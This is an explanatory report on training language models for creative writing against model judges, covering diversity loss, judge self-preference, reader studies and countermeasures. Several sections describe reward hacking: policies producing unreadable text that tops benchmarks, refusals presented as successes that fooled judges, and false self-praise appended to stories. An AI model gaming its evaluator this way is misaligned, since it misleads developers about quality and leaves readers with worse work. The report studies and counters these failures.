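Training can also reduce the variety of a model's responses, whatever the judge prefers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this in OLMo 3 after each training stage by collecting 16 responses to each prompt and calculating how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

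| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Version that answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The reasoning version lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate its two teacher models. The version that answers directly started from the reasoning version's fine-tuned model and was then trained on a wider range of examples, including responses from three GPT models. This second round of training restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of the diversity that remained. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when the loss happens, although the two versions end with about the same level of diversity.

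Other studies found the largest loss of diversity at different training stages. Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found the steepest drop in story diversity at DPO, while O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage.

On story prompts, 16 responses from OLMo's base model were about as varied in meaning as 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for both fully trained versions. Their vocabulary did not narrow in the same way, and in the reasoning version a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A language-model judge preferred both versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

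The versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept nearly all of the base model's story diversity, but they won only about half of their comparisons with the base model. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model's stories less varied. However, the rewards in these runs did not cover creative writing, so the runs don't show what happens when a judge scores the fiction, as one did in the run by Baldo and colleagues.

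The narrowing of a model's outputs explains why it repeats itself, but models from different companies could still each settle on a different story setting. For them to share one, such as a lighthouse, also requires a common preference, which could come from pretraining text, other models' outputs or the judges.

### How much comes from reinforcement learning

A model can have these habits without reinforcement learning on creative writing. The finished reasoning version of OLMo writes about Elara and lighthouses, although its reinforcement learning used rewards for verifiable results. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO removed 61 to 66 points of its diversity, while reinforcement learning changed it by 4 or 5. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly, since one of OLMo's teacher models, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with it, and OLMo could have copied habits that began there.

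The habit of mentioning goblins in OpenAI's models is the only one discussed here that a developer has traced to a particular reward, and there is no evidence that other companies' models share it. None of these studies traces the lighthouse, Elara or "barely above a whisper" to reinforcement learning, or measures how much reinforcement learning contributed to them. A judge could have caused any of these habits in some models, but this is unproven.

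Researchers could use OLMo's released versions to test where these habits come from with fairly little compute. They could ask the base model and the version from each later training stage for several thousand stories, using the same open request, and count the shared words. If the base model already prefers lighthouses to other settings, the preference comes from pretraining. A jump in the shared words after supervised fine-tuning would point to the example texts, and a jump after DPO would point to the preference pairs. To test whether a judge of fiction contributes, they would need to add a training run that uses one as the reward, then repeat it with another company's judge and see whether the same words increase.

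## When one model family both rewards and ranks the writing

Teams that train a writing model against a judge usually report their results on a public benchmark, and most creative writing benchmarks also use a language model as the judge. If the two judges share a weakness, a writing habit that earned undeserved reward in training also raises the benchmark score, and the team counts it as progress.

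The risk is greatest when the same model supplies the reward and scores the benchmark. The benchmark score is then just the training score on new prompts, so it can show whether the policy's habits carry over to those prompts, but not whether readers would like those habits.

Two models from one family, such as Alibaba's Qwen, are likely to share some weaknesses because their developer typically trains them on similar text with similar methods, though a larger model may catch what a smaller one misses. Models from different companies can share weaknesses too, for example if the companies use similar preference data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), cited in Nik Khah and Bahreini's *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), found that judges favour models related to them by training data or lineage.

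A judge from a different family than the reward model is still a better check than a closely related one. In the run by Baldo and colleagues, the EQ-Bench score fell while the reward rose, so the benchmark's judge can't have shared all of the reward model's errors. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models on eight separate scores from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on EQ-Bench's creative writing test, where the standard judge is a Claude model. Qwen3-8B's score on that test rose from 69.90 to 73.95. That gain can't be explained by a writing habit that only DeepSeek-R1 overrates, though it could be explained by one that both judges overrate.

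### Unreadable text with the highest score

The clearest published example comes from *Writing-Zero*, in which Jia and colleagues scored each model on WritingBench and with their own reward model. The two scales differ, so only the models' rankings can be compared.

| Model | WritingBench | Team's own scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model trained against a reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
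| Base model trained against a generative judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Supervised model trained against a reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Supervised model trained against a generative judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The policy that scored 8.87 on WritingBench had text that became largely unreadable. A team that relied on WritingBench would have chosen it over the policy that wrote better, which scored 8.29, below even the supervised model. The scorers also ranked the two policies trained from the supervised model in opposite orders, though by a smaller margin. Jia's team crossed out the 8.87 in its results because reward hacking may have inflated it.

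The anomaly may arise because the reward model and the critic, the model that scores WritingBench responses, come from the same family. Wu and colleagues report that the benchmark's critic is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Jia's team doesn't name the critic it used, but it copied DeepSeek-R1's score of 8.55 from the benchmark's published results, and Wu's team lists the same figure, so both teams probably used the Qwen critic. The policy was a Qwen model and the critic probably was too, but Jia's team doesn't name the model behind its reward model, so the link between the reward model and the critic is unproven.

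The policy's long explanations of its own merits are another possible cause. WritingBench scores each response against five criteria written for that prompt, and a critic from any family might give a high score to a response that claims to meet them. Researchers could separate the two causes by having critics from two families score the same texts with and without the explanations. If only the Qwen critic rated the unreadable text highly, its family would be the more likely cause.

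The critic's training data may make the evaluation more circular. *WritingBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, describes 50,000 training examples collected using language models, while Wu's team calls them human-annotated. If models supplied the scores in those examples, the critic was trained to reproduce other models' preferences.

The scorer used to detect the problem may work less well on other prompts, because Jia's team trained it on human preferences between responses to the same 211 prompts on which it then scored the models. The team reports that the scorer's results correlate strongly with human judgments but gives no figure. Since this scorer is itself a reward model, the anomaly doesn't show that reward models in general are unreliable. The scorer had an advantage over the judge used in training because it had learned from human preferences on the test prompts and because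 the policy had never trained against it.

### A Qwen model among Qwen judges

Wu's team, which trained a model to write texts thousands of words long, used Qwen models at nearly every stage:

| Job | Model |
|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Choosing prompts and setting target lengths | QwQ-32B, also from the Qwen family |
| Reward model for writing | Built on Qwen2.5-72B |
| Judge for Arena-Write, the team's own benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B |
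| Critic for WritingBench | Built on Qwen2.5-7B |

The team monitored training with Arena-Write. They had built their reward model from the same model that judged Arena-Write, so rising scores from the reward model and on Arena-Write were weak evidence that the writing had improved.

But the related judges did not always agree. When the policy planned before writing, its Arena-Write rating rose from 668 to 1,221. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 96% of comparisons. The same change raised its WritingBench score only from 8.04 to 8.12. The benchmarks use different prompts and scoring methods, and WritingBench may compress the differences between strong models, but using judges from the same family clearly didn't make the two measurements the same.

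Wu's team recognized that a single critic could introduce family bias, so it also had GPT-4.1 compare the finished model with six others on 200 prompts. The model's win rates ranged from 62% to 98.2%, with each tie counted as half a win. Three human annotators repeated two of the six comparisons. They called more ties than GPT-4.1 did, which lowered the win rate, but they still preferred the trained model. The improvement was therefore also apparent to judges outside the Qwen family.

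### Whether writer and judge acquire the same taste

The simplest explanation for a shared weakness is that the same training shapes both how a model writes and which writing it prefers. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, tends to make prose more predictable. If it also makes the model prefer predictable prose, a judge would reward the same predictability that post-training produced in its own family's writing.

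Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They followed OLMo-2 from its base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They followed Zephyr, which starts from Mistral-7B, through supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then had other models read the stories and measured how predictable each one was:

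surprise = average of −log P(next token, given the prompt and the story so far)

The base model of each family scored how surprising the other family's stories were, with a lower score meaning a more predictable story. Zephyr's stories scored 24.9% lower after supervised fine-tuning, and OLMo-2's scored 9.2% lower. Later training stages changed these figures little.

Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They gave the model a sentence that ended just before the verdict and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the result over both orders of the stories and fitted this formula:

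P(choosing x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal. If training gave the judge the same taste as the writer, b should become more negative at each stage. These are the values of b when the question was which story is better:

| Stage of the judge | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
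|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| After DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final stage | −0.069 | Same as DPO |

The pairs that OLMo-2 judged differed in surprise by 0.40 on average. For a pair with that difference, the base model's value of b adds 2.3 percentage points to the probability of choosing the more predictable story, and the final model's adds 2.8. Training increased the preference by about half a point, whereas the preference fell slightly in Zephyr's judges. With only ten prompts, OLMo-2's true increase could be larger, with a 95% upper bound of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most.

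This result counts against the simplest form of the worry, at least for small models. It is more reassuring for benchmarks than for training, because a preference of two or three points would rarely decide a comparison between clearly unequal stories but could build up over hundreds of updates. Because the pairs mixed stories from different training stages, the researchers could not separate a preference for predictable writing from a preference for stories by earlier or later versions of the model.

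The two researchers tried to remove this problem by pairing stories from a single model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, produced more surprising stories, but some no longer made sense. Choosing naturally surprising stories had the same drawback. In a blind reading of eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that favours predictable text may therefore sometimes be right, and a low predictability score is not evidence of originality.

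### Judges that fail on the word "creative"

Before measuring any preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. A judge passed if it chose the real story in at least 80% of 60 pairs.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
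| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 40% | 98% |

Both base models passed with either question, but every trained version failed when the question was about creativity. Most tended to answer "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as a synonym for "unusual".

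A larger judge might pass easily, and the failing judges did at least give varied verdicts on real pairs of stories. But the check takes so few resources that any team can run it before using a judge as a reward. The wording matters most if the rubric has a criterion for originality, since a policy trained against a judge like Zephyr's could earn credit for incoherence.

Training also strengthened more familiar biases. When the question was about creativity, both families' preference for longer stories grew. Swapping the order of the two stories changed OLMo-2's probabilities by an average of 0.15 before training and 0.37 at the end. Even when the question used the word "better", no judge reliably detected stories that answered a different prompt.

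### Preference for a judge's own family

No judge in that study read stories from its own model family, so the study doesn't show whether judges favour their own family's writing. Higher raw scores for that writing wouldn't prove favouritism, because the writing may be better.

*Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality with human annotations. As a simplified example, suppose a judge gives its own texts 8.0 on average and other models' texts 7.0, but differences in the human ratings account for only 0.6 of that gap. The remaining 0.4 is bias. Across more than 5,000 responses and nine judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically overrated their own responses and those of other models in their families.

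In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked the same medical answers with authorship hidden. Judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first (95% interval 1.23 to 1.31) than judges from other families placed those same answers. Differences in quality can't explain the gap, because both groups ranked identical text. Seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers when the rubric was removed and they were asked only about overall quality.

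The advantage was 1.22 positions for a judge's own answers alone. If judges favoured only themselves, averaging in a sibling model's verdicts should have roughly halved that figure, so the siblings probably favoured each other too. According to the study, two models per family are too few to separate the two effects properly. Its figures concern medicine and can't be applied to fiction.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some of a judge's apparent bias toward its own answers is confusion on hard questions. It compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. If the rates are 60% and 55%, only five percentage points count as self-preference. Applying this test to fiction would require readers to identify the weaker stories first.

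A judge's preference for its own model family affects training and leaderboards differently. In training, a bonus that every rollout gets equally cancels out of the advantage, so the preference matters only if rollouts that sound more like the judge's own writing get a larger bonus. In that case, the policy learns to imitate the judge. A leaderboard compares models from different families, so even a constant bonus for the judge's family can change the ranking.

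Family preference could also arise without any change in the judge's taste. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), whom Nik Khah and Bahreini cite, found that judges appear to prefer their own writing because they prefer text that is easy for them to predict, whoever wrote it. In the OLMo-2 family, stories from each successive stage up to DPO were more familiar to the trained model, even after the outside reader detected no further change, so the writing had become especially predictable to its own family. The small and inconsistent values of b suggest this effect would be weak in these judges.

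### The judges behind the leaderboards

Three well-known leaderboards use different judges. EQ-Bench's creative writing test, version 3, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, each model answers 32 prompts three times. Claude scores the 96 texts against a rubric and then compares models in pairs. The test includes measures against biases towards length, position, verbosity and "poetic incoherence", which resembles the nonsense that GPT models overrated in Heilig's experiment.

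According to EQ-Bench's notes, as quoted in Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI*, the benchmark does not control for a judge's preference for its own writing. However, EQ-Bench's older test of judges had separate columns for self-bias and family bias, as shown in its *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 73% of the Reddit votes collected by Fein and colleagues. Surge AI, which promotes a competing benchmark, reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is the lowest figure, not the average. The two percentages don't contradict each other because they concern different readers and texts.

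WritingBench relies on its single fine-tuned critic. The benchmark has about 1,200 prompts in six fields, only one of which is literature and art, so its overall score mostly measures academic, business, legal, educational and advertising prose. Wu's model had the highest overall score in its team's comparison, but in literature and art it scored 8.4, below DeepSeek-R1's 8.6.

The Lech Mazur Writing benchmark originally used seven models as judges. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each competing model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, which had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a motivation. All seven judges scored every story on 16 questions about character, plot, originality and other qualities. The final results of this version, from August 2025, cover 50 models. The benchmark now compares stories in pairs. This removes differences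 in how judges use the scale, but a preference shared by all the judges still affects the result.

### What a mixed panel fixes

A panel of judges reduces any bias that only one of them has. If one of seven judges adds 0.7 points to stories from its own family, the panel's mean rises by only 0.1. Using the median instead would usually reduce the effect further. But 0.1 points can still change the order of closely matched models, and a family with two such judges on the panel gets twice the benefit.

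Leaving out each judge's scores for its own family removes the bonus but creates another distortion. Different panels then score different models, so a family whose judge is unusually strict gains because its models avoid that judge's low scores. The organizers would have to adjust for each judge's strictness first.

Averaging does nothing about errors that all the judges share. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance S and an individual part with variance V, and the individual parts are independent. For a panel of n judges:

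variance of the panel's error = S + V/n

If S and V are both 0.5, a single judge has an error variance of 1. Using seven judges reduces it to about 0.57, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. The shared error is also the most harmful part after training. A writing habit that adds two points to every judge's score raises the panel's mean by two points, while one that adds two points to only one of the seven scores raises it by less than 0.3.

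Judges from several companies probably share fewer errors than judges from one, but the number of companies doesn't measure how independent the judges are. The deceptive refusals in the experiment by Liu and colleagues fooled two judges, both from OpenAI, and nobody has established how many judges from other companies would have rejected them. A better measure would be how often the judges make the same mistakes on stories that people have already compared, including stories from policies known to have hacked a judge.

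A panel is also more informative if its organizers publish each judge's scores separately, because an average hides differences between judges. If a policy trained against a Qwen judge scores far higher with the panel's Qwen member than with the others, people should read the stories before counting the gain as progress.

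## Whether lay readers like what judges like

Whether a judge agrees with human readers can depend on which readers are asked. A policy that fills its stories with similes and warm endings may be exploiting a judge whose scores don't match what people enjoy. But the judge may have learned what most people enjoy, and the complaints may come from experts and heavy users of these models. In that case the training worked, and the disagreement is about whose taste it should target.

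### What each explanation predicts

We can show that a judge is broken without appealing to literary taste. Nobody who asks for a story wants the unreadable text that topped one WritingBench comparison, or the refusals that GPT-4.1 wrongly favored. A judge that has learned popular taste correctly from ordinary stories can also fail on extreme ones, since a reader who enjoys one twist may not enjoy five.

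Some judges are also bad at predicting what appeals to people. In *CLIN*, the models' scores for the originality of short Persian texts had an average correlation of about 0.40 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement on the ranking and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was only 0.07 for attractiveness, and for emotion it was 0.20 on texts by people and 0.09 on texts by a model. However, many of these texts are a single sentence, and disagreement among the human raters would also lower the correlations.

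One argument for popular taste is that many judges are trained on the choices of ordinary people. An expert's taste also isn't automatically the right one for a product the public uses. Users who tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it, even though some of the company's testers felt something was off. Lay readers also often choose model-written prose when they don't know who wrote it.

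| Readers | If the judge is broken | If the judge has learned popular taste |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers who see one or two texts, blind | Don't prefer the trained policy's text | Prefer it |
| Expert readers | Dislike it | May dislike it |
| People who read many outputs | Dislike it | Like it at first, then tire of it |

A blind test with lay readers can settle the dispute, whereas rejection by experts is compatible with both explanations. The test needs to use text from late in training, because even a flawed judge usually improves the writing at first.

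### Lay readers and judge-favoured text

People largely agreed with a model judge about LongWriter-Zero, a long-form model trained by Wu and colleagues. When GPT-4.1 judged responses to real user requests, LongWriter-Zero's win rates against six rivals ranged from above 62% to 98.2%. Three annotators with undergraduate degrees compared it with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They also preferred LongWriter-Zero, but called more ties when the differences were subtle.

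Ties count as half a win, so they pull the win rate towards 50%:

win rate = w(1 − t) + t/2

Here t is the share of ties and w is the share of the remaining comparisons that the model wins. If w is 80%, the win rate is 77% with 10% ties and 65% with 50% ties. The human win rate may therefore be lower because GPT-4.1 chose winners based on differences that people found too small to matter, and not because people and GPT-4.1 disagreed about which text was better.

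This result favours the popular-taste explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. The annotators compared LongWriter-Zero with other companies' models, not with its own version from before reinforcement learning. LongWriter-Zero had also received extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens of books, reports and papers, which could account for part of its lead. The requests covered general writing as well as fiction. When Jia and colleagues had people compare two versions of one model trained against different judges, most verdicts were ties.

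In the online study by Fein and colleagues, readers preferred the reward model's highest-rated story to its lowest-rated one 56.4% of the time. The 95% interval would be about 52 to 61% if the roughly 460 choices were independent, but it is probably wider because many readers judged the same pair. An earlier version of the paper gives 57% for the highest-rated story and 41% for the lowest-rated one, so the lead is modest in both versions.

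The readers in this study saw stories that the reward model had selected from 64 drafts, not stories by a policy trained against it. Selection from 64 drafts is mild optimization, and it can't produce text that the original model would almost never write. The study therefore suggests that lay taste overlaps slightly with this judge's taste when optimization is mild and the judge should still be fairly reliable. It can't show whether lay readers would enjoy the epilogues and galactic settings that appeared when Baldo's team trained policies against the same judge.

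A judge that has learned what one group of readers enjoys can still predict another group's preferences poorly. The reward model, which learned from Reddit votes, picked the preferred text in only 53.75% of 1,959 pairs from LM Arena, a site where visitors compare models' answers.

### The same prose before lay and expert readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares the two groups directly. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs) to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by each author.

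The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The team also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison with those versions.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look larger than it is. If p is the probability that a reader chooses the AI excerpt, its published figures fit this formula:

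odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

The table shows the results for writing quality. The study gives the probabilities for the fine-tuned models, and the formula gives the other two.

| AI text | Readers | Odds ratio | Probability of choosing the AI excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | MFA-trained | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted models | General | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned models | MFA-trained | 1.87 | 58% |
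| Fine-tuned models | General | 5.42 | 70% |

The two groups therefore reached opposite verdicts on the prompted models' prose. This is the strongest evidence here that most readers don't share the experts' complaints. General readers' preference for that prose was modest, though, at 57%.

General readers also hardly agreed with one another. Their κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers. Two general readers who saw the same pair would choose the same excerpt only about 55% of the time. When a reward model is trained on many such choices, the individual differences largely average out, leaving the small shared preference for AI prose, which a policy can then amplify.

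Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, while 131 lay judges preferred the AI text. This probably isn't independent confirmation, because the study has the same number of expert writers, the same number of authors and much the same design. The 82.7% also fits the table if it counts each pair once, by the majority verdict of its three expert readers, which would be 124 of 150 pairs.

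### Whether lay readers like clichés or overlook them

The results for the fine-tuned models count against the idea that lay readers enjoy typical model prose. Fine-tuning removed many features of that prose, including its high density of clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The share of general readers choosing the AI excerpt rose from 57% with the prompted texts to 70% with the fine-tuned ones. If these readers had chosen the prompted texts for their clichés, that share should have fallen.

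More likely, general readers overlooked the clichés and chose the texts for other qualities. The comparison can't confirm this, because fine-tuning also made the prose more like that of admired authors. The second test also used only one model and fewer authors.

Clichés don't explain most of the experts' dislike either. MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose excerpts with higher AI-detector scores, and Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this link in the prompted texts. That estimate is hard to interpret because the detector flagged nearly every AI text and no human text, so its score mostly showed whether an AI or a human had written the excerpt.

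The experiment doesn't test a policy trained against a known judge. The prompted models are commercial systems from 2024, and their developers haven't disclosed how much of their style comes from judges. Fine-tuning on an author's books uses no judge. The experiment therefore shows that lay and expert readers can disagree about model prose, but not that training against a judge produced the qualities they disagreed about.

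A much larger public test found a smaller lead. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz in March 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But an AI model chose the human passages and then wrote its own version of each, and a large number of participants can't correct for the choice of passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that not all the human passages are especially good and that readers of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers.

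### What the two groups look for

The reasons readers gave help explain the split. In the study by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, or said a passage moved them. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the piece.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar division by analysing readers' choices rather than what they said. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and emotional tone. They then trained a separate model to predict each reader's choices and grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions. Two groups emerged, one mostly of lay readers and the other mostly of experts, although the method used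 no information about expertise.

The important features for the lay group included long and complex sentences, varied vocabulary and ease of reading. In the dataset where lay readers often preferred AI text, the AI text had longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary than the human text, but was also easier to read by a standard formula based on long words. The range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more for the expert group. The human stories that experts preferred were generally less positive, and their tone varied more.

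These profiles suggest that lay readers may enjoy rich prose if it is easy to follow. They don't suggest that lay readers would like the literary nonsense that GPT rated highly in Heilig's experiment, which is ornate and very hard to follow. A judge that rewards unusual words could therefore agree with lay readers early in training but disagree with them later, as the policy uses more of those words.

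The datasets also differ widely in how often readers preferred AI text, but not only because of the readers:

| Readers | Human writing in the comparison | Preference for AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | Film synopses by average writers | 57.59% |
| Literature students | Short stories by writing students | 22.95% |
| Critics | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.12% |
| Critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.16% |

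The experts compared AI text with much stronger human writing than the lay readers did, so the fall from 58% to 2% can't measure the effect of expertise. The study by Chakrabarty's team is better evidence on this point because both groups read the same excerpts. Marco and colleagues also caution that their feature analysis shows associations, not causes.

### The first meeting and the hundredth

A phrase can please a reader once and irritate the same reader at the hundredth meeting. A simple model shows how far a single test can mislead. Suppose that enjoyment of a phrase falls by a fixed amount each time a reader meets it:

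enjoyment at the nth meeting = a − b(n − 1)

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.05, the phrase adds one point of enjoyment the first time a reader sees it, adds nothing the 21st time, and takes away almost four points the hundredth time. If the phrase appears in half of a model's stories, someone who reads ten stories a day sees it for the 21st time within five days, while someone who reads one a week takes about ten months. A test that shows each person one story measures only a, and so does a judge that scores one story at a time.

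Heavy users and casual readers could therefore disagree about a phrase even if they had identical tastes. Experts may also have read more model prose than lay readers, which makes it hard to tell whether their judgments come from literary training or from familiarity with that prose. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA-trained readers made an average of about 51 comparisons each, counting both style and quality, while general readers made about 18. The experts had also written excerpts for the same tasks.

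Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could not account for readers' earlier exposure to AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing are accurate at detecting AI text. This suggests that exposure teaches people to recognize the habits of AI writing, but it doesn't show that they come to dislike them. OpenAI's goblins are closer to an example of dislike growing with exposure, since the company thought a single mention of goblins could be charming but retired the personality behind them after the mentions multiplied.

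An experiment could separate the effect of exposure from that of expertise. Researchers would randomly assign lay readers to read either 50 stories by one policy or 50 by many human writers. Both groups would then choose between the same two new stories, one by the policy and one by a person. If the group that had read the policy's stories chose its new story less often, repetition would be the likely cause, since neither group had more literary training.

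### Which exploits lay readers might accept

The dispute has no single answer, because the exploits differ in what they do to a reader.

| Exploit | Likely verdict of a lay reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable text, or a refusal presented as a success | Rejects it at once | The reader didn't get the story |
| False praise of the story, added at the end | Rejects it at once | The note adds nothing and is untrue |
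| Repeated epilogues and confrontations | Probably rejects them in a long story | The forum's voters favoured longer stories, but those stories were far shorter than the padded ones |
| Ornate wording | May enjoy it while the text stays easy to read | Lay choices go with varied vocabulary and readability |
| Warmth and sentiment | May enjoy them | Warm family scenes helped stories win votes, though sudden turns from despair to hope hurt them |
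| The same theme, name or phrase in every story | Accepts it once, then tires of it | The fault appears only across stories |

For unreadable text and false self-praise, the judge is simply wrong, and no appeal to popular taste can defend its scores.

The conclusions about padding, ornament and sentiment are inferences, because none of these studies took stories from a policy trained against a judge, changed only one of these features, and asked lay readers to choose between the versions. To test ornament, an editor could replace the elaborate similes in late-training stories with plain descriptions and keep the plot and dialogue the same. If lay readers preferred the plain versions but the judge scored the ornate ones higher, the error would be in the judge's scores. If lay readers also preferred the ornate versions, the developer would still have to decide whether to train for people who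 read one story or for people who read a hundred and may tire of the similes.

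## Countermeasures

A developer who has decided whose taste to train for still has to keep the policy from exploiting the judge. Some remedies change how training uses the judge's scores, and others tie those scores to human writing or to a stronger grader. A developer can also keep the same judge and remove overused phrases, or stop training before the writing gets worse.

### Counting wins instead of points

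A reward model's score has no upper limit, so a story that exploits the model successfully can get a far larger advantage than any other story in its group. Jia and colleagues prevented this with bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO), which randomly picks one of the 16 stories generated for a prompt as the reference. A generative judge compares each story with the reference and gives it +1 or −1, which is used directly as the story's advantage.

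Suppose one story scores ten points above 15 others that have nearly equal scores. Its advantage is about 9.4 if training only subtracts the group's mean, and about 3.9 if it also divides by the standard deviation. Under BRPO, the advantage can't exceed 1. BRPO's reference text comes from the current group because a text from earlier in training would soon become too easy to beat.

BRPO also drops a prompt when the 16 rewards add up to more than 9.6 or less than −9.6. If the judge ranks the stories consistently and without ties, a reference in kth place gives a total of 2k − 18, so BRPO keeps the prompt only if the reference places 5th to 13th. It then drops seven prompts in 16 on average, and in those it keeps, the four best stories always gain and the three worst always lose.

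These rules limit how much an exploit can increase the reward at once, but an exploit still increases it by turning losses into wins. The policy trained with BRPO did better on the team's own scorer than the one trained with GRPO against a reward model, but the two runs differed in both judge and algorithm. The team could have separated their effects by using the reward model's scores to determine wins and losses in BRPO.

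A better judge might have improved the result, but further training became too slow. Jia's team skipped any training pair on which the judge's attempts were all right or all wrong, which eventually ruled out more than 95% of the pairs. Requiring a rollout to win two separate votes to earn +1 raised the policy's score only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.86.

### Penalties added during training

In the Dynalize method, Baldo and colleagues keep the reward model but subtract points for habits that it wrongly rewards:

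r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score. The monitor, a large model called GLM 5.2, proposes new penalties every five steps. A second check rejects any proposal that overlaps with an active penalty, so that a story isn't penalized twice for the same fault. A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list of penalties.

A story that scored 12 with the reward model but triggered three penalties of 0.5 each would receive a reward of 10.5, so it would rank below a clean story that scored 11. If it had scored 12.6, its reward would be 11.1, and it would still rank above the clean story. An exploit therefore still increases the reward if it adds more than 0.5 to the reward model's score. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.5-point advantage corresponds to winning 62% of comparisons with an otherwise equal story.

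The penalties made a clear difference on EQ-Bench's creative writing test:

| Reward | Best score | Average late in training (steps 150–200) | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The score still fell after its peak, but by 1.6 points instead of 4.1. This evidence is partly circular, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark. A policy that learned to avoid whatever GLM 5.2 marks down would score well on the benchmark even if readers saw no improvement.

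Baldo's team checked for this problem in a separate counseling task, in which the policy replies to patients. Two other models graded the same conversations on a six-point scale. The policy trained with penalties scored 0.46 points higher with one grader and 0.64 higher with the other, compared with 0.45 higher with GLM. The team did not repeat this check for stories.

Checking every story against the penalties also adds to the cost of training.

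### Retraining the judge

A more lasting fix might be to train the reward model not to reward the exploits. Baldo and colleagues tried this in the counseling task. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs, each comparing a reply that triggered no penalties with a reply that triggered at least one. They then added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and trained a new reward model.

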